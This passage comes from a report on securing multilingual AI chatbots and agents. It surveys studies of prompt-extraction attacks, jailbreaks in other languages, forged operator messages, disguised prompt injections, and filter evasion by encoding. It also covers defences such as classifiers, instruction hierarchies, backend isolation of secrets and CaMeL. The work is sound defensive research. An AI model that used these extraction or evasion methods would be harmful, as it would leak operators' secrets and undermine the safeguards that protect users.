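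The first defence was a small classifier that labels replies as safe or unsafe. The researchers trained it on one model's replies to plain requests. It had an F1 of 0.89 on further replies from that model but only 0.68 on replies from the other five models, and nearly half of those it flagged as unsafe were safe. Both F1 scores are the best of 18 versions, so a developer who had to choose a version in advance would probably get slightly lower scores.

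The classifier scored higher on jailbreaks it had never seen, with an F1 of 0.87 for one kind and 0.89 for the other, but jailbreaks also produced many more unsafe replies, which makes a high F1 easier to get. About 64% of replies to the second kind were unsafe, so flagging every reply would have scored about 0.78. Doing the same for the other models' replies to plain requests would have scored only about 0.26, so the classifier's 0.68 on those replies may reflect more skill than it seems to.

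The second defence, a self-check, told the model to judge its own reply. Under the first kind of jailbreak, it cut GPT-4o's unsafe replies from 61% to 20% in English and from 63% to 15.5% in Bengali. But the smallest Qwen model's unsafe replies to plain English requests rose from 11.5% to 27.5%. Atil and colleagues suggest that weaker models follow the instruction less well. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's unsafe replies rose from 47.5% to 84.5% in English under the second kind of jailbreak.

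Developers cannot rank languages by safety from plain requests alone, because a jailbreak can reverse the order. In the same experiments, averaged over the six models, 7% of replies to plain requests were unsafe in English and 32% in Telugu. With the first kind of jailbreak, the rate rose to 58% in English but fell slightly to 29% in Telugu. Poor comprehension may again make Telugu look safer than it is, because Atil and colleagues did not count confused or useless replies as unsafe.

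The reversal does not hold for every model. With the second kind of jailbreak, GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 15% of requests in English and 82% in Bengali. A classifier therefore needs testing in every language with both jailbreaks and plain requests.

### Mixed languages

Code-switching made most classifiers less accurate. On a set of harmful requests that mix languages, PolyGuard's 7-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 88.6%, down from 94.1% on English versions of the same requests. PolyGuard's smallest version fell further, from 94.4% to 84.1%, and MD-Judge, an older guard model, fell from 91.2% to 50.0%. Llama Guard 3 stayed at about 80%.

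On another collection, PolyGuard did better on mixed text than on full translations (85.1% against 83.0%), perhaps because the mixed text still contained some English. Kumar and colleagues say that training on real conversations made PolyGuard more robust to mixed text. HaloGuard's translated prompts each use a single language, and *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that the model only partly covers attacks that mix languages, such as Hindi and English.

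### Attackers who adapt

The attacks in these tests were fixed in advance, but a real attacker can see which messages the application blocks and change them. In the SEA-Guard study, small changes to the spacing of harmful prompts made every classifier rate them as less harmful, with the largest SEA-Guard models affected least. That attack was also fixed, and an attacker who tried many such changes and kept the ones that worked would do better.

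Attackers can also improve their odds by trying repeatedly. The smaller HaloGuard missed 8.7% of harmful Thai prompts, so an attacker making 20 independent attempts would have an 84% chance of getting at least one past it. The main model might still refuse that prompt.

Attackers can also hide a request in a long text, beyond the part that the classifier reads. Astroware suggests checking the text in overlapping pieces. This covers the whole text but increases false alarms, because one suspicious piece is enough to flag all of it. If each of four pieces had a 4.3% chance of a false alarm, a harmless document would have about a 16% chance of being flagged.

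A classifier can be useful even if it misses some attacks. In the SEA-SafeguardBench study, blocking the prompts that Llama Guard 3 flagged reduced Gemma 3's rate of unsafe replies from 8.5% to 3.2%. A classifier also produces a warning each time it catches an attempt. If the application locked an account after three flagged messages, the attacker in the Thai example would have about a 24% chance of getting a message through before the lock, instead of 84%. Opening new accounts would raise that chance, but it would take time and might look suspicious.

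The warning is useful only if false alarms are rare. With a false positive rate of 2%, roughly one honest customer in 1,200 would trigger the lock within ten messages. With HaloGuard's false positive rate of 62.7% for Thai, more than 99% of honest customers would. A classifier could therefore catch most attacks in two languages but be a useful alarm in only one of them.

### Harmful content and data extraction

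Developers now have error rates for harmful-content detection in many languages from several large tests, but very little comparable evidence about data extraction. Astroware says that HaloGuard does not protect secrets.

The closest evidence comes from studies by Li and colleagues and by Muhtadi and Tazwar. Li and colleagues could not measure false alarms. Muhtadi and Tazwar covered only English and Bangla, and only instructions planted in documents. In IMDA's exercise, testers extracted GPT101's password even though it had a monitoring model.

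A classifier that checks replies may miss harmful replies to harmless prompts. In the SEA-SafeguardBench study, Llama Guard 3 misjudged more than 99% of such cases. Data can leak in the same way, when a chatbot answers an ordinary question with protected data. The study did not test leaks, so the error rate for them could be quite different. Developers who rely on such a classifier should still test it with innocent-looking questions followed by replies that contain protected data, in each language the application supports.

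## Can a model be trusted to keep a secret?

Models cannot reliably keep a secret. Some recent models have withstood long attempts to extract one, but most disclose information from their prompts under at least some kinds of questioning. Developers can reduce leaks by instructing the model to keep the information private or by filtering its replies. A stronger measure is secret isolation, which keeps the information out of everything the model reads.

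### Prompt extraction since 2023

Many companies have treated their system prompts as trade secrets. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, showed that users could easily obtain them. For each hidden prompt, they sent up to 105 short requests and trained a small model to pick the most believable reply. They counted an extraction as successful if that reply contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. Average success rates ranged from 68% to 95% across models, and GPT-4's was 86%.

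The models in that test had not been told to keep their prompts private. Microsoft's Bing Chat had been, but the researchers still extracted what appeared to be its prompt. Their request failed in English but worked in Japanese, probably because Bing Chat had a filter that looked for the English text. The researchers concluded that "prompts are not secrets".

Three years later, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. They put a random 16-character code in the system prompt and told each model never to reveal it, even in a translation or a riddle. An AI agent steered by a human researcher then tried to extract the code. It succeeded with 296 models, including the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from IMDA's exercise. Excluding 17 models that were unsuitable for the test,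 for example because they worked only with audio, the agent's success rate was 86%.

The 50 models that kept the code include Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7. Late in the study, about 2,700 further conversations extracted the code from only one more model. Newer models are not always safer. GPT-5 kept the code, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 released it. A single successful extraction counted as a leak, so the study does not show how often each model would leak.

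Four models released during the study brought the total to 300. In 170 of these cases, the agent's request involved a language other than English, and in 119 of those the language was French. The agent tried French first and moved on from each model that leaked, so this count does not show that French is the most dangerous language.

### The wording of an instruction

A plain instruction not to reveal the system prompt may do little. *Just Ask* (2026) tested four leading models with and without this instruction, and scored each extraction by how closely its meaning matched the real prompt. The instruction lowered the score by only 6.0% overall, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the score rose from 0.600 to 0.616. Even when the instruction described 29 known types of attack, scores stayed above 0.5. Two unrelated system prompts can also be somewhat similar in meaning, so a score of 0.5 does not mean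 that half the prompt leaked.

Wording an operator's rule more carefully can help a model keep it. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on many kinds of operator rule, such as forbidden words and forbidden topics. When users asked the models to break a simply worded rule, the models kept it 78.3% of the time. Adding a warning to ignore attempts to override the rule raised this to 93.2%. When the rule also prescribed the exact refusal, the rate fell to 85.0%, partly because a model that kept the rule but refused in its own words was now counted as failing.

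*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, August 2026) shows how fragile such gains can be. Rahman and Kim gave an agent a secret token and asked it to summarise a web page that contained a planted instruction to send the token to an outsider. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ignored the instruction in all 200 trials when it was openly worded. It often complied when the page presented the same leak as a routine technical step, such as adding a required code to a message. Rahman and Kim then varied the confidentiality rule.

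| Rule in GPT-4o's instructions | Share of disguised attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No confidentiality rule | 38.1% |
| Ordinary rule against disclosing the token | 31.9% |
| Broad rule against signing, encoding, logging or sending the token "in any form" | 0% (0 of 120) |
| Similar list of actions, without "in any form" | 48.8% (39 of 80) |

The ordinary rule made little difference, if any, since the gap between 31.9% and 38.1% could be due to chance. The broad rule worked only with its catch-all phrase. The results don't show that the narrower list was worse than the ordinary rule, because they varied from run to run. With the ordinary rule, the success rate was 31.9% in one run and 40.0% in another.

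The 0% also does not show that the broad rule would stop new attacks. The new disguises Rahman and Kim tried failed even against the ordinary rule, so they could not test the broad one. Rahman and Kim also did not vary the language. A developer who translates "in any form" into Khmer would have to check that the phrase still covers translations, hints and changes of script.

### Hardened prompts on real websites

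Many small businesses get their chatbots from plugins, ready-made components that connect a website to a company's model. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 of these plugins, found on more than 10,000 websites in 93 languages. They compared three system prompts on 11 models: a basic one, a hardened one that told the model not to disclose data or leave its role, and a third that added a ban on writing code.

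Hardening worked well against prompt extraction when the attacker could only send ordinary user messages. Extraction succeeded 28% of the time with the basic prompt, 0% with the hardened one and 1% with the version that banned code. All the leaks from the basic prompt came from four of the models.

Eight of the plugins had a more serious flaw. They let the visitor's browser send the whole conversation history with each message and did not check whether the visitor had altered it. An attacker could therefore add a false message that appeared to come from the operator. With such a message, extraction succeeded in 54% of attempts against the basic prompt and 60% against the hardened one. (Only the five OpenAI models accepted these messages, so the averages cover fewer models.)

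Chatbots on live websites had the same weakness. When Kaya and colleagues asked 300 of them for their system prompts, a plain request worked on 1% and forged operator messages worked on 56%. To prevent this forgery, the server should store the conversation itself and accept only the newest message from the browser.

Hardening also did nothing to stop attackers from misusing a tool. In one test, the attacker tried to make the chatbot use a notification tool to send a malicious link to the company's staff. Attacks sent as ordinary user messages succeeded in 37% of attempts with the basic prompt and 38% with the hardened one. A rule about disclosure does not cover instructions for a tool, which need separate checks.

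### Boundaries and instruction hierarchies

Marking which text comes from the operator gives weak protection on its own. Rahman and Kim found that disguised attacks on an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 21.2% of the time without marked boundaries and 38.8% with a separate channel for the web page. SecAlign, a version of the model trained to ignore instructions in that channel, leaked in 32.5% of trials. It resisted an ordinary injection in all 20 trials, so the training worked on the kind of attack it was meant for. Each figure comes from a single run, so the results do not show that boundaries made the attacks more successful.

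An instruction hierarchy goes further by ranking the sources. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a study from OpenAI, describe the ranking as a series of steps. The model starts with every possible reply and takes the sources in order of authority: the model's provider, the application's developer, the user, and finally the results of tools. At each step it applies this rule:

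allowed replies = replies allowed so far ∩ replies that this source's instructions permit

The symbol ∩ means the replies in both groups. If no reply is in both, the model ignores the lower-ranking instruction. Suppose the shop forbids its assistant to reveal a PIN. If a user asks for an answer in Khmer, the assistant gives one, since many Khmer replies do not contain the PIN. If a user asks for the PIN, the assistant refuses, because no reply can both contain it and leave it out.

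Models do not follow this rule automatically, so Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow it. A second model wrote attacks against the current version, a short program checked whether each reply followed the operator's rule, and training rewarded the replies that did. They also included harmless cases, such as a password the operator had said was not confidential. Without these cases, the trained model refused too often, and its average helpfulness score was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

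They then paid 127 people in the United States to attack the models, with extra money for each success.

| Version | Tasks in which the attacker succeeded | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After hierarchy training | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a second check on replies | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Training made a large difference, but even if each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts would have about an 86% chance of at least one success. If every customer's conversation has the same password in its prompt, one leak exposes it for all of them.

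Other models vary widely in how reliably they follow rules about disclosure. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, models followed these rules 82.0% of the time when the challenge came from a user and 80.3% when it came from text in a tool's result. Against tool-result attacks, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never failed, while the 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 followed the rules only 2.1% of the time. The attacks were fixed in advance, so real attackers, who can adapt, would probably succeed more often.

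### Filters on the reply

An output filter can block a secret after the model has written it. The simplest kind looks for an exact match. It uses few resources and can be very effective, because it works the same way however the attacker persuaded the model. Serpa and colleagues counted a success only when the exact code appeared in a reply, so an exact-match filter would have blocked all 300 successful replies.

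Attackers would then ask for the code in a different form. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested a filter that blocked any reply sharing a run of five tokens with the hidden prompt. With the filter in place, all of their original requests failed on three models. When they asked for disguised replies, they still extracted between 68% and 80% of the prompts from the largest Llama 2 model. They extracted almost none from the small Alpaca model, because it was bad at following the disguise instructions. More capable models can therefore be harder to filter.

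In a multilingual chatbot, an ordinary translation may be enough to hide a secret from a check. The table shows how different checks would handle the password "SUNFLOWER" from IMDA's GPT101 application.

| What the reply contains | Exact match | Match against a list of variants | Check on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "SUNFLOWER" | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| "bunga matahari", the Malay translation | Missed | Caught if listed | Caught if the checker knows Malay |
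| "सनफ्लावर", the English word in the script used for Hindi | Missed | Caught if listed | Caught if the checker can read the spelling |
| A hint about a tall yellow flower | Missed | Missed | Caught if the checker makes the connection |

A long random password has no meaning to translate, but the model can still encode it or spread it over several messages. Names and addresses are harder to protect, since a Khmer name may have several spellings in Latin letters and software cannot easily list them all.

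Pattern matching can protect data that the developer does not know in advance, such as phone numbers, but the patterns have to suit each language. A rule that recognises only the digits 0 to 9 will miss a phone number in Khmer or Thai numerals. Software can convert all numerals to one form and remove spaces and hyphens before it applies the rule.

Such conversions help only with the disguises the developer has thought of. Rahman and Kim built a filter that undid several common encodings, and it blocked every attack that used them. They then tried a simple letter-substitution code that the filter did not cover, and all 20 attempts succeeded.

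To recognise a leak in any form, a check on meaning needs to:

- know what information to protect, and whether the current user may see it
- recognise translations, local spellings and cultural references in each supported language
- read earlier replies, since several small hints may add up to the whole secret
- let through harmless uses of the same words, such as a question about sunflower seeds

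The last requirement differs by language. In Malay, "matahari" on its own means "sun", so a checker that treated the word as a leak would block replies about the weather. Developers therefore need harmless examples and a separate threshold for each language, as they do for an intent classifier.

The second check in the study by Guo and colleagues was of this general type. A copy of the model read the conversation and judged whether the reply had followed the operator's instructions. Attackers succeeded in about 31 of 265 tasks without the check and 19 of 268 with it. The improvement is promising but could be due to chance. All the attackers worked in the United States, so the result is weak evidence of how such a check would perform in Khmer or Thai.

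Another approach is to look for a pattern across the user's questions. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a detector for attacks in which no single question is clearly suspicious. It links each question to the most similar earlier one, then uses a neural network to classify whether the resulting chain looks like an attempt to extract the system prompt. AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of attacks, wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless questions, and took about 0.03 seconds per question.

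AdvGuard does not read the replies, so it cannot detect whether a leak has occurred. It also works within one session and would not connect questions from two accounts. To use it in another language, a developer would need a similarity model that works in that language and can recognise related questions even when the user switches languages.

### Keeping the secret out of the prompt

OWASP's 2025 list of risks includes an entry on system prompt leakage. According to the entry, which Serpa and colleagues quote, a system prompt "should not be considered a secret", and developers should not use it as a security control either. It warns them not to put database logins or API keys there. (An API key is a password that one program uses to identify itself to another.)

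Suppose the shop gives a discount to staff who type the password "SUNFLOWER" into the chat. The developer can put the password in the system prompt, with instructions to grant the discount only to people who know it. Or they can keep it in the backend, the part of the application that runs on the company's servers. In that case, the model passes the user's guess to a small program, which compares it with the stored password and returns only "correct" or "incorrect".

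| | Password in the prompt | Password in the backend |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can read | The password and the rule | The user's guess and the result |
| What decides whether the guess is right | The model | Ordinary software |
| What a fully manipulated model can reveal | The password | The existence of a password check |
| Main remaining risk | Any successful extraction | Guessing, or a break-in to the server |

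With the backend version, it does not matter whether the attacker writes in English, Khmer or a mixture of the two, because the model cannot translate, encode or hint at a password it has never read. The software should limit guesses, because "sunflower" is an ordinary word. It should also apply the discount itself, or an attacker could persuade the model to act as though the check had succeeded.

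Even this version exposes the password to the model when a real staff member types it into the conversation. The password may also end up in the chat logs. A separate login page avoids both problems because the password never enters the chat.

The same principle applies to the application's own credentials. Suppose the assistant needs to ask a delivery company where order 1182 is. The model writes a request that contains only the order number. Software then adds the API key, sends the request and gives the model the answer without the key. The developer also has to remove the key from error messages, since some services repeat the whole request in them. If the key allows only tracking, an attacker who misuses the tool still cannot cancel a delivery.

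For customer records, the software should select which records to fetch based on who has signed in. The customer number must come from the login, not the model, because a user could manipulate the model into supplying someone else's number. If a customer asks for the address on another person's order, whether in one question or a series of smaller ones, the database returns nothing, so the model has nothing to disclose.

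Search needs the same restriction. If the chatbot in the audit by Li and colleagues had searched only the documents its user was allowed to read, it would not have found other people's details.

Placeholders can hide personal data that the model must mention but does not need in its prompt. Software replaces a customer's phone number with a label such as PHONE_1 and stores the real number separately. The model writes that the driver will call PHONE_1, and the software inserts the number just before showing the customer the reply. This is easy when the number comes from a labelled field in a database.

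Free text is harder because the software first has to find the personal data. Khmer is normally written without spaces between words and has no capital letters, so a program that relies on English writing conventions may miss a name. Placeholders can also make replies less natural in languages where the form of address depends on a person's age or gender. Developers should test this method in each language, which they would not need to do for a password that stays in the backend.

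Rahman and Kim tested a form of isolation by splitting an agent into two parts. One part read the web page but did not have the secret. The other had the secret and chose the actions, but never saw the page. None of the 80 disguised attacks succeeded, and the agent still wrote a useful summary for 9 of 10 harmless pages. The attacks failed largely because the design kept the planted instruction from reaching the part with the secret. The task also suited this design, because the agent could choose its action without knowing what was on the page, which many real tasks do not allow.

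### Information the model has to read

An assistant has to read at least part of a customer's order to discuss it. Isolation can limit its access to that one customer's records, and often to a few fields. If the customer only wants to know when a parcel will arrive, the software can leave out the address, but it has to give the model the delivery date.

Data can still leak in several ways. A thief who has signed in to a customer's account can read whatever the customer can. An attacker could plant an instruction in a delivery note for the model to send the customer's own details elsewhere, so the application also needs checks on actions. One person's records may also contain another person's data, such as the address of a friend receiving a gift.

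Staff assistants are a harder case. An employee who handles complaints may be entitled to open any customer's record, so checking the employee's identity does not narrow the data much. The software can instead load only the record for the complaint the employee is working on, and raise an alarm if someone opens hundreds of records in an hour.

A developer cannot isolate the operator's instructions either, because the model has to read them to follow them. The developer can still ask the model not to repeat them, but should write them assuming that customers and competitors will eventually see them. A rule that would stop working once people knew about it, such as a secret phrase that unlocks refunds, belongs in the backend.

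## How can software check what the model tries to do?

Secret isolation limits what a manipulated model can reveal, but the model may still issue refunds, send emails or delete files when it should not. Zero-trust execution limits those actions by requiring ordinary software to approve each one. The software's rules work the same way in every language, but they cannot detect whether the model has understood the user, and they do not check the text of the model's replies.

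### Zero trust in ordinary computer security

Companies traditionally relied on a firewall at the edge of the network to keep outsiders out. Anyone inside could reach many machines, so an attacker who broke into one computer could often move on to others. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a NIST guide (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), advises organisations to assume that an attacker is already on the network and not to trust a request merely because it comes from inside.

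In the zero-trust design that Rose and colleagues describe, a policy decision point compares each request with rules about who may do what, and a policy enforcement point opens or blocks the connection. They compare the space behind the checkpoint to an airport's boarding area, where everyone has passed the same security check and counts as trusted. Zero trust makes that space as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to each database or service. Users get only the permissions they need for a task, and access to one resource does not grant access to another.

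Anyone whose text a chatbot's model reads can influence the model's requests. Under zero trust, software should therefore check a refund request from the model the same way it checks one from the customer's own browser. An older design would trust the model's request because the model runs inside the company's own systems.

Rose and colleagues note that their principles do not cover anonymous public services, because an organisation cannot impose internal policies on the general public. The organisation may still be able to apply some of the principles to registered customers. The shop's chatbot could therefore tell anyone the opening hours but require a login before giving a refund.

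*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes similar limits for government chatbots. Each conversation would get a cryptographic token listing the databases and functions the chatbot may use, and nothing the user types could extend the list. Patil's simulation covered four other layers of the design, so it provides no evidence on how well the token works.

### The vending machine and IMDA's three measures

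In the vending machine attacks that IMDA describes, each tester had a balance of $0.50 and the soda apparently cost $1.00. One tester claimed in English that a promotion had cut prices by 90%. Another claimed in Chinese that an emergency had changed the price to $0.50. Both times the model determined that the balance was sufficient and made the same call to the purchase tool, `vend_item(item_name="SodaPop")`.

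IMDA's first measure removes text that imitates a tool call from the user's message. This helps if the application finds tool calls by searching text for a pattern, because it might otherwise run a call that the user typed. But both testers described a situation in ordinary words and the model wrote the call, so their messages contained no call to remove. Removing such text can also damage harmless messages, such as a programmer's question about a function with a similar name.

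The second measure rejects any tool call without an internal tag. It could block tool calls that a user sends straight to the server. This is a realistic risk, since Kaya and colleagues found website chatbots that accepted forged operator messages. But the vending machine's own model made the purchase calls, so they would have carried the tag. The tag shows which component made a request, not whether a customer tricked it into doing so. Used alone, this measure trusts any request that comes from inside the system, which is the mistake zero trust is meant to correct.

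The third measure, checking a structured request against a policy, is only as good as the policy. A rule that the item must exist and that the model may use the purchase tool would have allowed both sales. The software also needs the real price and the customer's balance:

```
function buy(item_code, session):
    customer = session.customer          # from the login
    item = stock.find(item_code)         # from the database
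    if customer is missing or item is missing:
        return "refused"
    in one transaction:
        if item.quantity < 1:
            return "sold out"
        if customer.balance < item.price:
            return "balance too low"
        subtract item.price from customer.balance
        subtract 1 from item.quantity
    dispense(item)
    return "sold"
```

With this rule, both attacks fail with "balance too low" because $0.50 is less than $1.00. The transaction makes the database finish one purchase before another can change the same records, so two simultaneous requests cannot spend the same money. For a real promotion, staff change the price in the database and the rule applies the new price.

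The model supplies only an item code. If the tool also accepted a price, the model could pass on a false price from the customer, so developers should not let the model supply any value that the software can look up. A code is also safer than a name in a multilingual application. A model answering in Chinese might request soda by its Chinese name, and the software would refuse a legitimate sale because it could not find the item.

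IMDA writes that with these measures "execution remains controlled regardless of App output". This is true only to the extent that the rules have no gaps. Genie-MCP, one of the two hard applications in the exercise, had coded limits on commands, folders and words. The folder check examined the text of a file's path without following links, so a path that began in a permitted folder could lead to a restricted one. The word filter searched for forbidden words before the system expanded wildcard characters into full file names. In both cases, the software should have worked out which file the action would affect and checked that, instead of checking a description of the action.

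A simple rule could help protect the invoice application, AIAP, even when an attack has completely fooled the model. Hidden text in an image contained an instruction to replace the payee's account number. Software could compare the number in the payment request with the one on file for that supplier and send any mismatch to staff, without needing to find or understand the hidden text.

### How CaMeL separates plans from untrusted text

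A purchase is easy to check because a database holds the right price. Whether an assistant should send an email is harder to check because the same email could be what the user wanted or what an attacker planted. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design for this problem.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works and give an example in which an assistant finds Bob's email address in a team's messages and tells him when a meeting starts. In simplified form, the plan is:

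```
messages = read_channel("general")
address  = extract("Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. It has not seen the team's messages, so text planted in them cannot change the plan.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A quarantined model reads the messages and extracts the address. It has no tools, so a planted instruction cannot make it send anything.
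4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. The address gets a label showing that it came from the channel, and anything the program derives from the address inherits the label.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function receives the tool's name, the values and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

If an outsider posts a message in the channel with a false address for Bob, the quarantined model may return that address, but the outsider cannot add a new step, such as forwarding the team's files. The policy determines whether the meeting notice goes to the wrong person. It could deny any message to an address from an untrusted source or ask the user to confirm it.

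CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it would not have protected the vending machine. The planning model could have planned the purchase based on the false promotion. CaMeL is most useful for assistants that read emails, documents or web pages on behalf of an honest user. A public chatbot whose customers may be attackers still needs rules such as the price check.

### Security and lost tasks

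Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals involving office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than defences that mark untrusted text or repeat the user's instructions after it, though it completed modestly fewer tasks.

They then adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents, in which a coordinating agent gives work to specialised ones. The table shows the success rates of 949 attacks on each model. In the last column, the agents used an extended version of CaMeL called multi-CaMeL.

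| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL helped most with the two models that were easiest to attack. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks adapted to the model might still succeed. They ran CaMeL without any policies, so the results measure only the benefit of separating the plan from untrusted text, not how well policies stop an attacker who changes a value, such as Bob's address.

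The few attacks that got through CaMeL passed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of agents to send a colleague a summary of job applications, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent put the summary, with the planted instruction, into its request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the extra email. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. Its interpreter blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool.

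Agents also complete fewer tasks with CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, which tests teams of agents on industrial maintenance, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the strongest of the five, the average drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points across all five models, but by less than one point for the two strongest.

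Most of the failures happened because the planning model had to write its program before it had any results. An ordinary agent can add steps as it goes, but a CaMeL agent can only follow paths already in its plan. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers had to add this to the tool descriptions.

Such a design is especially unsuitable for some tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on tasks that require them to change their plans and follow at least one helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a website's directions for completing a form. *AutoDojo* (2026) cites AgentDyn results in which CaMeL completed no tasks with any model and no attacks succeeded. An agent that completes nothing can have a perfect security score, so developers should always check both the task completion rate and the attack success rate.

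Peters-Gill and colleagues also describe a fault in CaMeL's labels that other researchers found. Suppose a plan sets delivery to "standard" and changes it to "express" if an email contains the word "urgent". If the word is missing, "standard" may keep its trusted label, even though the email's sender determined the outcome. Multi-CaMeL has the same fault, so its 0% success rate does not prove that the software always enforces the separation.

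Another limit is that CaMeL checks policies one tool call at a time, while the program is running. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose policy requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan omits the approval, CaMeL detects this only at the disconnection step, perhaps after a long analysis. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks every path through the plan before any tool runs. If a path violates a policy, CaMeLoT sends a description of that path to the planning model to repair the plan. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as closing every incident ticket before finishing. However, it simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

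### Does the language of the request matter?

The price rule would have blocked both the English and Chinese vending machine attacks, because they produced the same tool call. But rules based on permissions only catch actions that the user has no right to take. If the model misunderstands a customer, it may request a permitted action that the customer did not want. For example, a customer with two orders might ask in Khmer to cancel the second, and the model might request cancellation of the first. The software would then cancel the wrong order, because the customer owns it and the policy allows cancellation.

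In *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) measured how much language affects agents. They translated 805 tasks from four English benchmarks into 11 other languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese and Korean. The tools and information the agents used stayed mainly in English. The table gives results for GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, and the Agent Security Benchmark (ASB), a set of attacks.

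| | English | Average of the other 11 languages | The other 11, translated into English first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA tasks completed | 47.4% | 35.8% | 42.0% |
| ASB attacks that succeeded | 32.7% | 47.3% | 40.4% |

Translating the requests into English before the agent read them closed about half of each gap. Translation errors may explain part of the rest, since the text had been translated twice. Native speakers checked a quarter of the original translations and judged that 94.2% kept enough of the meaning to answer the question.

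Agents did almost as well in other languages as in English on mathematics and programming, where much of the input is formulas or code. On GAIA, agents working in other languages often went wrong at the start. Hofman and colleagues found that in 85.7% of the tasks that the agent completed only in English, its first plan in English was closer to the request than its first plans in the other languages.

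The security result is harder to interpret. Hofman and colleagues write in one place that they preserved the attack prompts exactly, and in another that direct translations of English jailbreaks were enough to cause violations. The higher success rate could therefore come from the language of the attack, the language of the task, or both. The researchers did not test a zero-trust rule, so their results do not show how many attacks one would have stopped.

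A smaller test of Gemini showed the opposite pattern. In the Google DeepMind report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) translated planted instructions from English into Chinese, French, German and Spanish. An automated search had developed the instructions to steal passport numbers from Gemini 2.0. The translation was less effective in 74% of cases, especially when the original had worked well. Some weak instructions became more effective, most noticeably in Chinese.

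This does not show that Gemini was safer in those languages, because the search had selected wording that worked in English. A translation would work less well even if the model were equally vulnerable in both languages. An attacker could run the same search in Chinese. Shi and colleagues describe the experiment as a baseline, not a systematic study.

### When the checker is another language model

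A validation layer loses its independence from language if it uses a model to make decisions. Developers may still want to use a model, because it can assess situations that no rule covers. Shi and colleagues tested a classifier that reads the user's request and the proposed tool call, but not the untrusted email or document. If the user asked for a summary and the agent tries to send an email, the classifier can detect the mismatch. It was the strongest defence in their comparison. It may miss an attack that resembles the user's request, such as one that forwards emails to the attacker instead of the user's work account. A coded rule could check for this by comparing the two addresses.

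In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 such checkers on 1,220 proposed actions. They translated the user's request into Amharic, French, German, Swahili or Turkish but kept the action and everything else identical, so a checker's verdict should have stayed the same.

ShieldAgent, a model trained for this job, changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili. Only 1.6% changed when the researchers merely altered the spacing in the English request. A changed verdict was not always worse, and ShieldAgent in fact blocked fewer harmless actions in every translated language. Other checkers did become less accurate:

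- With requests in Amharic, Nemotron Nano 9B caught 7.4 percentage points fewer attacks.
- Nemotron 3.5 30B, a larger model, blocked 5.0 points more harmless actions in Amharic.
- One Turkish translation made TS-Guard block 92% of the steps in a task, up from 12% in English.

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no significant change in error rates, although the researchers did not test Claude in Swahili or Amharic. Gemini gave the same verdicts even when they removed the user's request, so it seems to have been consistent because it judged the action without using the request. Such a checker might recognise an obvious attack in any language, but it could not tell whether a harmless-looking action was the one the user wanted.

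### The missing multilingual test

No published study appears to have tested CaMeL or a similar design with non-English requests. Non-English tests of simpler defences are also rare. Muhtadi and Tazwar knew of no earlier system for detecting indirect injections in several languages, and *INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark of such attacks on agents, uses only English.

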